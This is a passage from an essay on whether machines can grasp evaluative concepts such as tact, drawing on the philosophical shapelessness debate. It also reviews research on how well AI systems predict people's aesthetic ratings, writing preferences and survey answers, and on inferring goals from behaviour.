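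Shapelessness is compatible with *supervenience*, a principle most philosophers accept, which says that two acts cannot differ in tact unless they also differ in some neutral respect. If two acts have the same complete neutral description, including their circumstances, they must get the same verdict. Someone with unlimited memory could therefore in principle store the verdict for every such description in a table. But if "tactful" is shapeless, the entries for tactful acts have no neutral feature in common that separates them from the other entries. The outsider has seen only a few entries, and she needs some such regularity to work out the others.

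The philosopher R. M. Hare thought the outsider's task was easy. According to Blomberg, Hare imagined a hard-bitten man who recognises the qualities that people call kind but doesn't admire them. The man could surely predict that people would also call someone with very similar qualities kind. Blomberg replies that Hare has assumed what he needed to show, namely that the qualities people call kind are neutral and recognisably similar.

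Hare's example also doesn't count against McDowell, who never said that the outsider must *share* the community's admiration. Bernard Williams, another critic of the two-part analysis, said explicitly that an observer could learn to anticipate how people use such a word without holding their values, but that she would have to grasp the point of the word in imagination. Blomberg complains that nobody has clearly explained what this grasp is, if it is neither sharing the value nor knowing a neutral equivalent of the word.

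### Is there really no pattern?

Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* distinguishes two readings of McDowell's claim. On the weak reading, no neutral pattern is part of the *meaning* of "tactful". On the strong reading, there is no neutral pattern at all, so no amount of research would uncover one.

The weak reading is plausible and poses little problem for the outsider. A child can understand the word "water" without knowing any chemistry, but chemists still discovered that water is H₂O. In the same way, the outsider might discover a neutral pattern in tactful acts that no one at the care home has thought of. Only the strong reading implies that there is no such pattern to discover. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong reading in the literature, and McDowell himself claimed only that supervenience does not rule it out.

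Kirchin sides with McDowell, but the argument works only if there are infinitely many ways of being kind. If there were just five, or 20,005, a patient outsider could eventually list them. The evidence that there are infinitely many consists of examples like the chocolate, and Kirchin concedes that these persuade mainly people who already suspect the conclusion.

He therefore retreats to the more modest claim that kindness *could* be shapeless. An outsider who happened to have a complete list would never know that it was complete. But most people are confident that they can apply "kind" to new cases, and Kirchin thinks this confidence would be strange if all they had was such a list. He doesn't regard the argument as conclusive. The argument is also more of a problem for theories about ordinary speakers than for machines, because the people at the care home can check the outsider's predictions.

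Väyrynen's own objection is that shapelessness, if it exists, isn't specific to values. Nobody has defined "horse" or "red" without relying on the idea of a horse or of red. The same seems to be true of "painful", which Väyrynen doesn't count as an evaluative word. Computers have for years been good at picking out horses in photographs, so outsiders can learn to apply at least some words whose instances they can't describe in other terms.

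McDowell might accept the comparison, since he thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on habits people acquire when taught to do it. But a machine that does arithmetic has either acquired enough of those habits or managed without them, and the same could be true of a machine that recognises tact.

Väyrynen also argues that many evaluative words follow a neutral pattern once the context is clear. What counts as selfish varies from one conversation to another. But suppose the people in one conversation call someone selfish if he prefers a given amount of happiness for himself to ten units more than that amount for others. An outsider can then identify selfish acts by comparing amounts of happiness, without any view about whether selfishness is bad. This helps her only if she can tell which standard people are using, which they often leave unsaid.

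Words for what people feel may be the hardest. According to Blomberg, Blackburn thinks that "cruel" and "courageous" have a neutral shape, since courageous people, for example, overcome dangers that would daunt others. The words he calls shapeless include "funny" and "gross". Humour is clearly a felt value, and a pun, a pratfall and a well-timed silence may have nothing in common except that people find them funny.

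But a system can study the fact that people find them funny. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, describes a view drawn from McDowell on which our response unites the things we call by such a word, and the things themselves need not be alike. On this view, a system looking for what funny things have in common should look at the audience as well as the jokes. It would still have to predict which new jokes will make Ana laugh, and these may differ greatly from one another. But her brain is finite, and something in it presumably determines whether she laughs.

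### Patterns without rules

The main argument *against* shapelessness also starts from the fact that people are finite. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Jackson, Pettit and Smith pointed out that people learn words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new ones. They thought the best explanation is that the examples have something in common, which learners come to recognise. Otherwise it would be astonishing that people agree about new cases.

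The pattern the examples share may be complicated. It may be *disjunctive*, meaning that every example has at least one feature from some set, though no single feature belongs to all of them. Jackson and his co-authors also describe how verdicts change as neutral information comes in. An act seems wrong when we learn that it broke a promise, right when we learn that it saved a life, and wrong again when we learn that it led to many more deaths.

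Tsu, who defends shapelessness, argues in one of his replies, following Jay Garfield, that people with limited minds can learn a pattern only if it is short and clear, and that nobody has produced such a pattern for "kind" or even for "game". Artificial neural networks are a reason to doubt that learnable patterns must be short and clear.

To see how such a network handles tact, suppose that tact depended only on whether the carer mentions a problem and whether the resident can fix it. Mentioning it is tactful if he can fix it and tactless if he can't, and the reverse is true of silence. Let *m* be 1 if the carer mentions the problem and 0 if not, and let *f* be 1 if the resident can fix it and 0 if not.

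A simple scoring rule gives each feature a fixed number of points. It calls an act tactful if *am* + *bf* + *c* is above zero and tactless if it is below. No choice of *a*, *b* and *c* classifies all four cases correctly. The two tactful cases require *a* + *b* + *c* and *c* to be positive, so their sum, *a* + *b* + 2*c*, must be positive. The two tactless cases require *a* + *c* and *b* + *c* to be negative, so their sum, which is also *a* + *b* + 2*c*, must be negative.

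A network with a middle layer solves the problem. One unit in the middle switches on when *m* + *f* is above 1.5, which happens when the carer mentions something the resident can fix. Another switches on when *m* + *f* is below 0.5, which happens when she keeps quiet about something he can't fix. The network classifies the act as tactful if either unit is on. Training can produce these units without anyone designing them. It starts with arbitrary numbers, compares the network's answers with people's, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors.

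In this example the same act, mentioning a problem, counts for tact in one case and against it in another, just as refusing chocolate can be cruel or kind. A pattern can include such reversals, so they show only that it doesn't work by adding up fixed points for each feature. Real tact depends on far more than two features, and a large network may spread what it has learned about them over millions of numbers that no one can turn into a rule.

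Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from such networks. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of the view that morality has no general principles, took them as support. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), he denies that learning moral concepts from examples requires the kind of similarity that only believers in general principles can accept. Blomberg reports that Dancy appealed to neural networks to show that someone could master a shapeless concept. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini trained simple networks to classify moral cases and used the results to question Dancy's appeal to them. Much of Guarini's discussion concerns whether there is a *surveyable* standard, one of limited length and complexity.

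Dancy and Jackson disagree about whether what the network has learned should count as a pattern. If the network is right about new cases, the care home's managers can use its answers without settling that disagreement, even if no one can state what the cases have in common.

Several of Tsu's other replies make an outsider's task easier. He cites the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify robins as birds faster than penguins. This suggests that people learn a word from its typical examples rather than from something all its examples share. He also cites John Horty's work on *defaults*, rules of thumb that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". These are objections to Jackson's account of how people learn words, but an outsider can also learn typical examples and rules of thumb, and she can do so without sharing anyone's feelings about birds.

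Tsu makes a better point about similarity. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals with different structures, but people call both of them jade. Whether they are alike depends on how one compares them. The outsider at the care home has the same problem. Keeping quiet about Ana's red eyes is very different behaviour from asking about her husband, but the two are very alike as ways of sparing her loneliness. If the outsider's notes record only who spoke and for how long, the outsider can't learn this likeness from them by any method.

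Tsu also observes that acts with no feature in common may still show *some* order. That limits what shapelessness could prove about machines. A planning system that judges nineteen out of twenty new cases correctly is useful, even if no neutral description would enable it to judge the twentieth correctly.

### Is a trained network an outsider?

Kirchin insists that McDowell's outsider may not imagine being one of the insiders or use her own evaluative concepts to understand theirs. If she did, her success would show only that she was turning into an insider.

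A system whose only data are staffing rotas, fall reports and conversation lengths meets those conditions. If managers asked it to learn which acts are tactful, McDowell's pessimism would probably be justified.

By contrast, a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing. That writing includes novels in which one character winces at another's remark, letters asking an advice columnist whether to mention a dead husband, and arguments about whether someone was being tactful or just cowardly. The model therefore learns "tactful" along with "considerate", "clumsy" and "nosy", and the reasons people give for using these words. McDowell argued that someone might be unable to master an evaluative word from neutral descriptions alone. The model has never had to, because its training text also includes people's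 evaluations.

The model isn't an insider either. In a passage that McDowell relied on and Tsu quotes, Stanley Cavell says that people understand each other's words because they share "routes of interest and feeling, senses of humor", and much else. A language model has been trained on text about those feelings, but there is no good reason to assume it has them.

How much this matters depends on how far explanation can replace sharing. Tsu gives the example of a grown man in China who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see this as an act of filial piety. A foreigner might watch it several times and have no idea why the man does it. If someone explained that he is behaving like a child so that his parents won't feel old, most foreigners would see the point, and might recognise filial piety the next time it took an unfamiliar form. The explanation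 may work so well because the foreigner has parents of his own, which a language model doesn't, however many explanations it has.

The model most resembles Williams's observer, who doesn't share a community's values but grasps their point in imagination. Blomberg's complaint is important here, because whether a model can grasp that point depends on what grasping it means. If grasping the point of "tactful" means being able to say what would make a remark hurtful, and to apply the word correctly in unfamiliar situations, then anyone can test a model for it and measure how well it does. If it means feeling some of the discomfort that tact spares people, then a model without feelings fails by definition. But then McDowell's argument adds nothing to Jackson's, because the model is like Mary before the burn, who could tell who was in pain without knowing what pain is like.

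Even a model that passed every test would have learned how people *apply* the word, and Väyrynen points out that insiders may be mistaken about which acts fall under their own evaluative terms. Suppose all the staff think it tactful never to mention death to the residents, and a new carer says this is cowardice. A model trained on what the staff say would correctly predict that they will disagree with her. It could also have learned from other people's writing how someone might defend her. But, as with the greatness of *Oppenheimer*, predicting everyone's verdict may not settle whether she is right.

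## How well do machines predict what people feel and like?

Researchers have compared machines' predictions with people's own ratings and answers. Machines that feel nothing predict a group's average reaction to a picture well, but they have much more trouble predicting which of two competent stories readers will prefer, or how one particular person will answer a question. All these experiments test predictions of what people report, so they are evidence about feelings only as far as the reports are.

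### Average reactions to pictures

Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, tested 180 computer-vision models, 160 of which they counted as purely perceptual. A typical one had learned to name the objects in photographs, with no training on feelings. The human ratings covered one collection of 900 pictures, rated for arousal (how stirred up people felt), valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the picture was) and beauty, and another of 562, rated for beauty alone.

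A vision model turns a picture into numbers called features, with a long list of them for each of its layers. The researchers fitted a formula that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, choosing the weights that brought the total as close as possible to the average human rating. They fitted the formula on every picture but one, used it to predict the rating of the picture they had left out, and repeated this for each picture.

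For the 900 pictures, the predictions of 72 models trained to recognise objects had an average correlation with the group's ratings of about 0.69 for arousal, 0.66 for valence and 0.75 for beauty. (A correlation of 1 means that predictions and ratings rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no such relation.) The average model's predictions matched the group's ratings more closely than 74% of individual raters did for beauty, but only 17% for valence.

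Conwell and colleagues call these machines "affectless", which is true of the features but not of the whole procedure. The networks that produced the features had not been trained on human ratings, but the weights in the formula came from human ratings, so the models didn't work out what people find beautiful on their own. The experiment shows that a network that has learned to recognise objects already has most of that information in its features, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The learning matters, because no network with random connections did better than its trained counterpart.

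The formulas also transferred only partly to new pictures. A formula fitted to landscapes in either collection predicted the beauty of landscapes in the other with a correlation of about 0.46. A formula fitted to faces in one collection predicted almost nothing about the other (a correlation of 0.06).

### How good could a prediction be?

Whether 0.75 is a good score depends on the best score a model could get. If the researchers had recruited different people, the average ratings would have been slightly different, and no model can predict that difference from the picture. To estimate its size, they repeatedly split the raters into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings, correcting for the smaller number of raters in each half. For the beauty of the 900 pictures, the corrected correlation was 0.989. This is a *noise ceiling*, an estimate of how closely the average ratings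 from two full-size groups would agree.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for. Dividing it by the square of the noise ceiling gives the share of the *explainable* variance:

explainable variance explained = (correlation with the ratings)² ÷ (noise ceiling)²

This is 0.746² ÷ 0.989², or about 57%, for the average model's predictions of beauty. The best purely perceptual model reached 73%, averaged over the four sets of ratings.

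Models that had learned to match pictures with captions did better still, and the best explained 87%. That model had trained on 400 million captioned pictures, compared with a little over a million for most of the others, so it could have done better because of the extra pictures rather than the captions. But when Conwell and colleagues compared models with the same architecture and the same training pictures, those that had also learned from captions still had an advantage.

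Language models can make similar predictions without a fitted formula. In *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes*, Romeo and Testolin (2025) showed GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,356 pictures and asked each model to pretend to be a person in a psychology experiment. GPT-4o's ratings came closest to the human averages, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.91 depending on the feeling. The pictures are available only on request, so they were probably not in the models' training data.

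GPT-4o often overestimated how strongly people felt, particularly for pictures that provoked strong reactions. It rated one picture's sadness at 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, while people's average rating was 1.4. Its errors were also larger for pictures that people disagreed about. When the researchers asked the models the same question ten times, the answers varied less than answers from different people did. Sometimes a model explained its rating as if it were a particular person, such as a vegetarian, but the models didn't reproduce the range of reactions in a real group.

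### Choosing the better piece of writing

Collections like these range from unpleasant scenes to pretty landscapes, and a model can get a high correlation just by telling such pictures apart. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tests finer distinctions. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from poetry to advertising copy. The model has to pick the text that human annotators preferred, so random guessing would score 50%.

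Twenty language models wrote the texts. The researchers removed any with serious grammatical mistakes, factual inconsistencies or a clear failure to follow the instructions. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, mainly for creativity and style. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the lengths were not too different. (The match in length was loose. The preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones.)

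Developers train *reward models* on human judgements to score a chatbot's answers, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Reward models reach 95% on the objective tasks in an older benchmark, where the worse answer may be false or unsafe. On WritingPreferenceBench, four standard reward models averaged 52.7%. Fourteen general-purpose language models, asked to judge the pairs by creativity, style and emotional resonance, averaged 53.9%.

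Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mostly teaches reward models to detect errors. Their results support this for most of the standard models they tested, but one row in the table of results is probably a copying mistake. Two quite different reward models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English scores in every genre but one, where they score 48.0 and 49.0. That is very unlikely to happen by chance. Leaving out one of them would raise the average only to 53.5%, so the mistake hardly affects the conclusion.

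Individual models differed more than the average suggests. RM-Mistral-7B got 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs right. Guessing would score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of cases, so this model had clearly learned something about which texts people prefer. AceMath-7B comes from a project on mathematical reasoning, so there is no reason to expect it to judge poetry well.

The paper's most optimistic figure, by contrast, overstates how well the models did. Its abstract gives 81.8% as the accuracy of generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose, but that is one model's score in English. The researchers tested three such models in two languages, and the six scores range from 50.3% to 81.8%, with an average of about 65%. Reasoning in itself doesn't explain the best score, because general-purpose models that reason at length did no better as judges than those that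 don't.

People may not be able to get a perfect score either. Since a pair needed only two of three votes, the average annotator could have agreed with the benchmark's answers as little as two-thirds of the time. Most of the machines scored well below two-thirds.

Newer judges have done slightly better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, gave a sample of the same pairs to models including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. Scores ranged from 51% to 64% and averaged 58%. The highest score came from Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, so a model that is better at most tasks isn't necessarily a better judge of writing. Stronger models have come out since.

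The models scored poorly partly because the order of the texts affected their choices, which has nothing to do with taste. The researchers showed each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the two results. For 62% of the pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the text in the same position both times. It was therefore right once and wrong once on each of those pairs, and scored exactly 50% on them however well it could judge the writing. Its overall score was 58.4%, so it was right on 72% of the pairs for which it chose the same text both times. By the same calculation, GPT-4o-mini was right on only 55% of its consistent pairs, and it had far fewer of them.

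### Shared and private taste

Group averages and majority verdicts leave out most of what makes one person's taste different from another's. For example, suppose people rate some paintings, and the variation in their ratings has three sources. *Shared taste* accounts for 30% of the variation. *Private taste*, which is specific to each person, accounts for 40%. The other 30% is noise, such as a passing mood or a careless click.

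If we average the ratings of 100 people, the shared part of the variation stays at 0.3, while the private part and the noise mostly cancel out, shrinking from 0.7 to 0.7 ÷ 100 = 0.007. Shared taste then makes up 0.3 ÷ 0.307, or about 98%, of the variation in the averages. A model that predicted shared taste perfectly would therefore seem almost perfect when tested on the averages, but its correlation with any one person's ratings would be only √0.3, or about 0.55. A model that also predicted private taste would reach √0.7, or about 0.84.

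"Explainable variance" here covers only what people's reactions have in common. There are presumably reasons why Ana likes one painting and Ben another, but the measure counts their disagreement as noise. The best perceptual model explains 73% of the shared variance, not 73% of all the variance in people's reactions.

Conwell and colleagues also measured how much people agreed by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. Among the 562 pictures, the correlation was 0.58 for the beauty of landscapes but only 0.28 for that of art. The models' predictions were also less accurate for art, correlating with the group's average rating at 0.45, compared with 0.88 for faces.

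The researchers then fitted a separate formula to each person who had rated the first collection, using the 224 or so pictures they had seen. The average correlations fell to between 0.38 for arousal and 0.43 for beauty. For beauty, the correlation was 0.67 for the most predictable person and slightly below zero for the least predictable. People whose taste was close to the group's were easier to predict. For arousal, the average of other people's ratings predicted a person's reactions better (0.48) than a formula fitted to that person's own ratings (0.38). The comparison isn't quite fair, because the other people had seen and reacted to the picture in question. Still, it suggests that the personal formulas captured little of what distinguished one person's reactions from another's.

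Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, separated the two kinds of taste more directly. Using features from models that process both images and text, they fitted one formula to a person's own ratings of 100 pictures and another to scores that weren't specific to that person. They then used both formulas to rank 50 new pictures for the same person. They did this for 200 people who had rated photographs and 200 who had rated artworks.

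The personal formula hardly helped with photographs. With one of the models, its ranking had an average correlation of 0.611 with the person's own, compared with 0.603 for the general formula. It helped more with artworks, where the figures were 0.568 and 0.420. Personal ratings did help to predict the actual scores that people gave to photographs, but mostly because some people give higher scores than others. Knowing that someone gives high scores doesn't help to choose a photograph for them.

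Some people may still have private taste in photographs. Ryu and Yanaka found that the personal formula had a clearer advantage for the 50 people whose ratings of photographs agreed least with the general scores, for example 0.463 against 0.422 with one model. An experiment in which most people agree is therefore a weak test of whether a system can learn individual taste.

The same study suggests that asking a model for its opinion can be a poor way to find out what it has learned about taste. When the researchers asked the model to score the artworks in words, its answers correlated at only 0.176 with people's ratings. The general formula, which also had no information about the individual, did more than twice as well using that model's own features. The language models that judged pairs of texts may have done worse for a similar reason, since Ying and colleagues asked them for verdicts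 in words and did not fit a formula to the annotators' choices.

### One person's photographs

In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) tried to predict people's private taste by asking them about it. Thirty people in their twenties, 25 of them men, each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. A language model then interviewed each of them using 35 questions, including ones about the subjects they liked in pictures and what gave them goosebumps.

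To predict a person's taste, the researchers took an image network that had learned the average taste of a large group and adjusted it using that person's own ratings. A language model used the interview and the photographs with the largest earlier prediction errors to propose descriptions that might explain the person's taste. Another language model scored how well each description fitted each photograph, and a final model learned to combine these scores with the image network's prediction.

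On 45 photographs that the system had not trained on, its predictions differed from the person's rating by 0.549 points on average, compared with 0.561 for the image network alone. The difference was statistically significant but small, about 2%. On photographs that people had given the full 5 points, the system's error was on average 21% lower than the network's.

The interview's contribution to this result is less clear than Abe and colleagues suggest. Without the interview, the system's average error rose by only 0.003 points, to 0.552. They take the interview to be crucial because the system's advantage over the image network was then no longer statistically significant, but a result that just passes a significance test may hardly differ from one that just fails it.

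Each participant also predicted how five fellow participants would rate the 45 photographs, after studying each person's 255 other ratings and a summary of their interview. These predictions had larger errors than any others in the experiment. The participants would have done better by giving each photograph the average rating from the other 29 participants. Their mistakes nearly always leaned towards their own tastes.

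The system beat the best of the five human predictors for 22 of the 30 people, and the image network without the interview did so for the same number of people. That is good evidence that a machine can predict a stranger's taste in photographs better than a person working from the same data. None of the human predictors knew the participants well, so the experiment doesn't show how a machine would compare with Ana's husband, who had watched her choose pictures for decades.

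### Why beating a second rating is easy

More than two weeks later, the participants rated the same 45 photographs again. The system's predictions were closer to the original ratings than the new ones were. Abe and colleagues suggest that an AI system may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person can later. The result doesn't show that the system knows people's taste better than they know it themselves.

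Suppose Ben's liking for a photograph is stable at 3.5. His ratings vary randomly around 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6, because he is sometimes tired or has just seen a better photograph. If these errors follow a bell curve, their average size is about 0.8 times the standard deviation.

- A predictor that knows Ben's liking perfectly always says 3.5. It misses his rating by 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.48 on average.
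- Ben's second rating has a random error of its own. The difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85, so he misses his first rating by about 0.68 on average.

The perfect predictor beats Ben's second rating because it has no random error. An imperfect predictor will also beat his second rating if its mistakes about his liking are independent of his random errors and have a standard deviation below 0.6. An average miss of 0.549, like the system's, would correspond to mistakes with a standard deviation of about 0.34. On these figures, the predictor could misjudge Ben's liking by more than a quarter of a point on a typical photograph and still be much more accurate than his second rating.

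The figure of 0.6 is an assumption, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it. The system had learned from 255 of each person's ratings, so many of the random errors had cancelled out, while the person's second rating was a single attempt. A fairer test would let Ben average several ratings. With the same noise, the average of four would miss his fifth by about 0.54, slightly less than the system did. His taste might also have changed during the two weeks, so his new rating could be exactly right about what he likes now.

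### Answering as a particular person

Other researchers have tried to predict a much wider range of answers. They give a language model a lot of information about a real person and tell it to answer new questions as that person would. They call the result a *digital twin*.

The largest test so far has been discouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, created a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a model that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and background. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared each person's answers with the twin's. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article or to accept an algorithm's role in hiring. Most of these are opinions and choices rather than pure feelings, but people differ on them.

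Peng and colleagues used two measures. *Accuracy* is 1 minus the size of the miss divided by the length of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. *Correlation* measures whether the people who gave higher answers to a question were also the ones whose twins gave higher answers. The researchers compared the full twins with simpler versions:

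| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and religion | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of about 75% is only about 12 percentage points better than the 63% that random answers get. Adding the hundreds of extra answers to the demographic facts improved accuracy by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant. It did raise the correlation, but only to about 0.20.

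Peng and colleagues use an example to show how correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might predict 3 for both, missing by one point each. Twins built from fuller data might predict 3 and 5, which still misses by one point each but puts the two people in the right order.

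The measure that matters depends on the decision. If the care home's managers have to choose one breakfast time for forty residents, they need to know roughly how much the residents mind getting up early, and a twin that gives everyone a sensible average answer may be good enough. But if they can let ten people sleep in, they need to know which ten mind most, so the correlation matters.

People's inconsistency explains some of the low correlation, but probably not most of it. If people's answers to a question correlated at only 0.6 with their answers two weeks later, a perfect twin could still reach √0.6, or about 0.77. The choice of model doesn't seem to explain the rest. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any version was 0.232.

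An earlier study by Park and colleagues seemed much more encouraging. Its twins, built from two-hour interviews with about a thousand Americans, scored 85% on a long-running survey of social attitudes. That figure is the twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which the person gave the same answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers and the twin matches 68%, the score is 68 ÷ 80, or 85%.

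Dividing by people's consistency is reasonable, but the resulting score can exceed 100%. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. Two of their answers will match with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A twin that always gave the usual answer would match 90% of the time, and so score 90 ÷ 82, or 110%. Ben's second rating raised the same problem. Most of the interview study's score also didn't depend on the interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that the study's published version gives 0.83 for twins built from the interviews alone and 0.74 for twins built from demographics. The interviews still helped, and by more than the survey answers did in Peng and colleagues' accuracy figures.

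The interview study also reported a much higher correlation than 0.20, because it calculated correlations across questions for each person instead of across people for each question. Suppose a twin of Ana predicts that she likes chocolate more than asparagus, and asparagus more than cold porridge. If most people rank these foods the same way, the twin will get a high correlation across foods without any information about Ana. Only a comparison between people shows whether twins can predict that Ana likes asparagus and Ben doesn't.

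Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same gap using several newer models. On 17 tasks, accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and correlations across questions were medium to large. But correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers might produce. The digital twins were also more rational than the people they imitated. In one vaccination scenario, roughly 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but the models predicted that only 0.2% to 9.4% would.

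Kinzinger and Hartmann had the best results. They built digital twins of 500 people from a German household survey. The survey has followed the same households for decades and covers topics ranging from work to household equipment. Their highest accuracy was 78.8%, and their highest correlation across people was 0.590, about three times what Peng and colleagues found. More information about each person helped, but with diminishing returns.

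The difference probably comes largely from the questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested their twins on 183 questions held back from the survey that had supplied the twins' information. Someone's answers about their job and family are a good guide to their other answers on the same subjects. Peng and colleagues ran entirely new studies, often with unfamiliar materials. So a twin of Ana might predict her bedtime well from what she has said about her mornings, but be no use for predicting whether a new carer's jokes will make her laugh.

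What people write about themselves may be less useful than their answers to relevant questions. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave older models, including GPT-4, a person's social-media posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and neither did adding more of them. Zhang and Ma found that well-chosen information can make a large difference. Twins given only the answers most relevant to personality predicted it almost as well as twins given everything.

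The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Di Cursi and colleagues found that the models were more accurate for people near the middle of a personality scale and often gave middling answers for those at the ends. A planning system with the same tendency would underestimate the distress of the residents who most mind being woken early.

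## Can feelings be inferred from what people do and say?

A system could predict everything Ana does at the care home, and every rating she gives, and still be wrong about how she feels. The experiments on pictures, stories and digital twins wouldn't have detected this error, because they didn't penalise a model for having the wrong explanation of someone's answers. The explanation matters once the system has to act. If Ana takes the cake at tea because she loves it, the kitchen should bake more, but if she takes it out of habit, more cake may not make her any happier.

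*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. It represents a person's goal as a *reward function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) pointed out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour depends on both the reward function and what they call the *planner*, the person's way of choosing, with all its biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

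### Cake or fruit

Suppose Ana can have cake or fruit, and takes the cake every day. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Enjoyment of cake | Enjoyment of fruit | Way of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes what she enjoys more |
| Contrarian | 0 | 1 | Takes what she enjoys less |
| Creature of habit | Anything | Anything | Takes cake regardless |

All of them predict that she will take cake tomorrow. But a kitchen that wants to please her should serve cake if she is a cake-lover and fruit if she is a contrarian. If she is a creature of habit, her choices give the kitchen no information about what to serve.

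Watching her for longer doesn't help. If she takes a scone and leaves the biscuits, we can extend the contrarian explanation by saying that she prefers biscuits. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

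When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation of Ana must contain enough to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that does what she does. But a few extra lines can turn that program into a bad explanation. One version has her do the same things whatever her goal is, so she acts purely from habit. Another gives a score of 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to everything else, then chooses the highest score. This makes her perfectly rational, and implies that when she trips on the carpet, she wanted to trip more than anything else.

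They argue that a sensible explanation of Ana's behaviour has to be longer, because it must record where she goes wrong and by how much. For example, irrelevant numbers can sway what people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the explanation must be longer is a conjecture, and a critic could reply that the shortest program for Ana's behaviour would itself have to represent what she enjoys, since her enjoyment helps to cause what she does. But something would still have to label that part of the program "enjoyment" and not "dislike". A program that reverses all her enjoyments and has her choose what she enjoys least is only a few characters longer, so simplicity gives little reason to conclude that Ana loves cake rather than dislikes it.

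An extra assumption can separate them, such as "people usually take what they enjoy more, if they know both options and nothing interferes". That rules out the contrarian. It also lets the staff test for habit by swapping the plates. If Ana now takes fruit from the place where the cake used to be, something other than enjoyment is guiding her choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. These assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and nobody can deduce them from observation alone. The paper compares this with Hume's claim that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is". Calling Ana's choice a mistake means holding it to a standard, and people disagree about standards. In one set of experiments on gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

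"Normative" fits some of these assumptions better than others. Whether Ana enjoys cake is a fact about her, so "people usually take what they enjoy" is a factual generalisation, even if nobody could establish it from choices alone. But deciding what Ana *really* wants requires a normative standard, given that she enjoys cake, regrets it afterwards and has promised her doctor to stop.

One of the paper's examples suggests that a person's reasoning can reveal a goal that their behaviour doesn't. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Because the reasoning differs, someone who could follow it could tell which goal she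 had, provided they knew what each step in her head stood for.

### Goals that leave no trace in behaviour

Most researchers in the field assume a model of how people choose, commonly that they take better options more often, but not always. In the standard formula, the probability of taking an option is proportional to exp(*βR*), where *R* is its reward and *β* measures how consistently the person takes the better option. If Ana takes cake over fruit nine days in ten, *β* times the difference in reward must be ln 9, or about 2.2. The difference is then 2.2 if *β* is 1, but 1.1 if *β* is 2. So her choices don't show whether she strongly prefers cake and chooses less consistently, or slightly prefers it and chooses more consistently.

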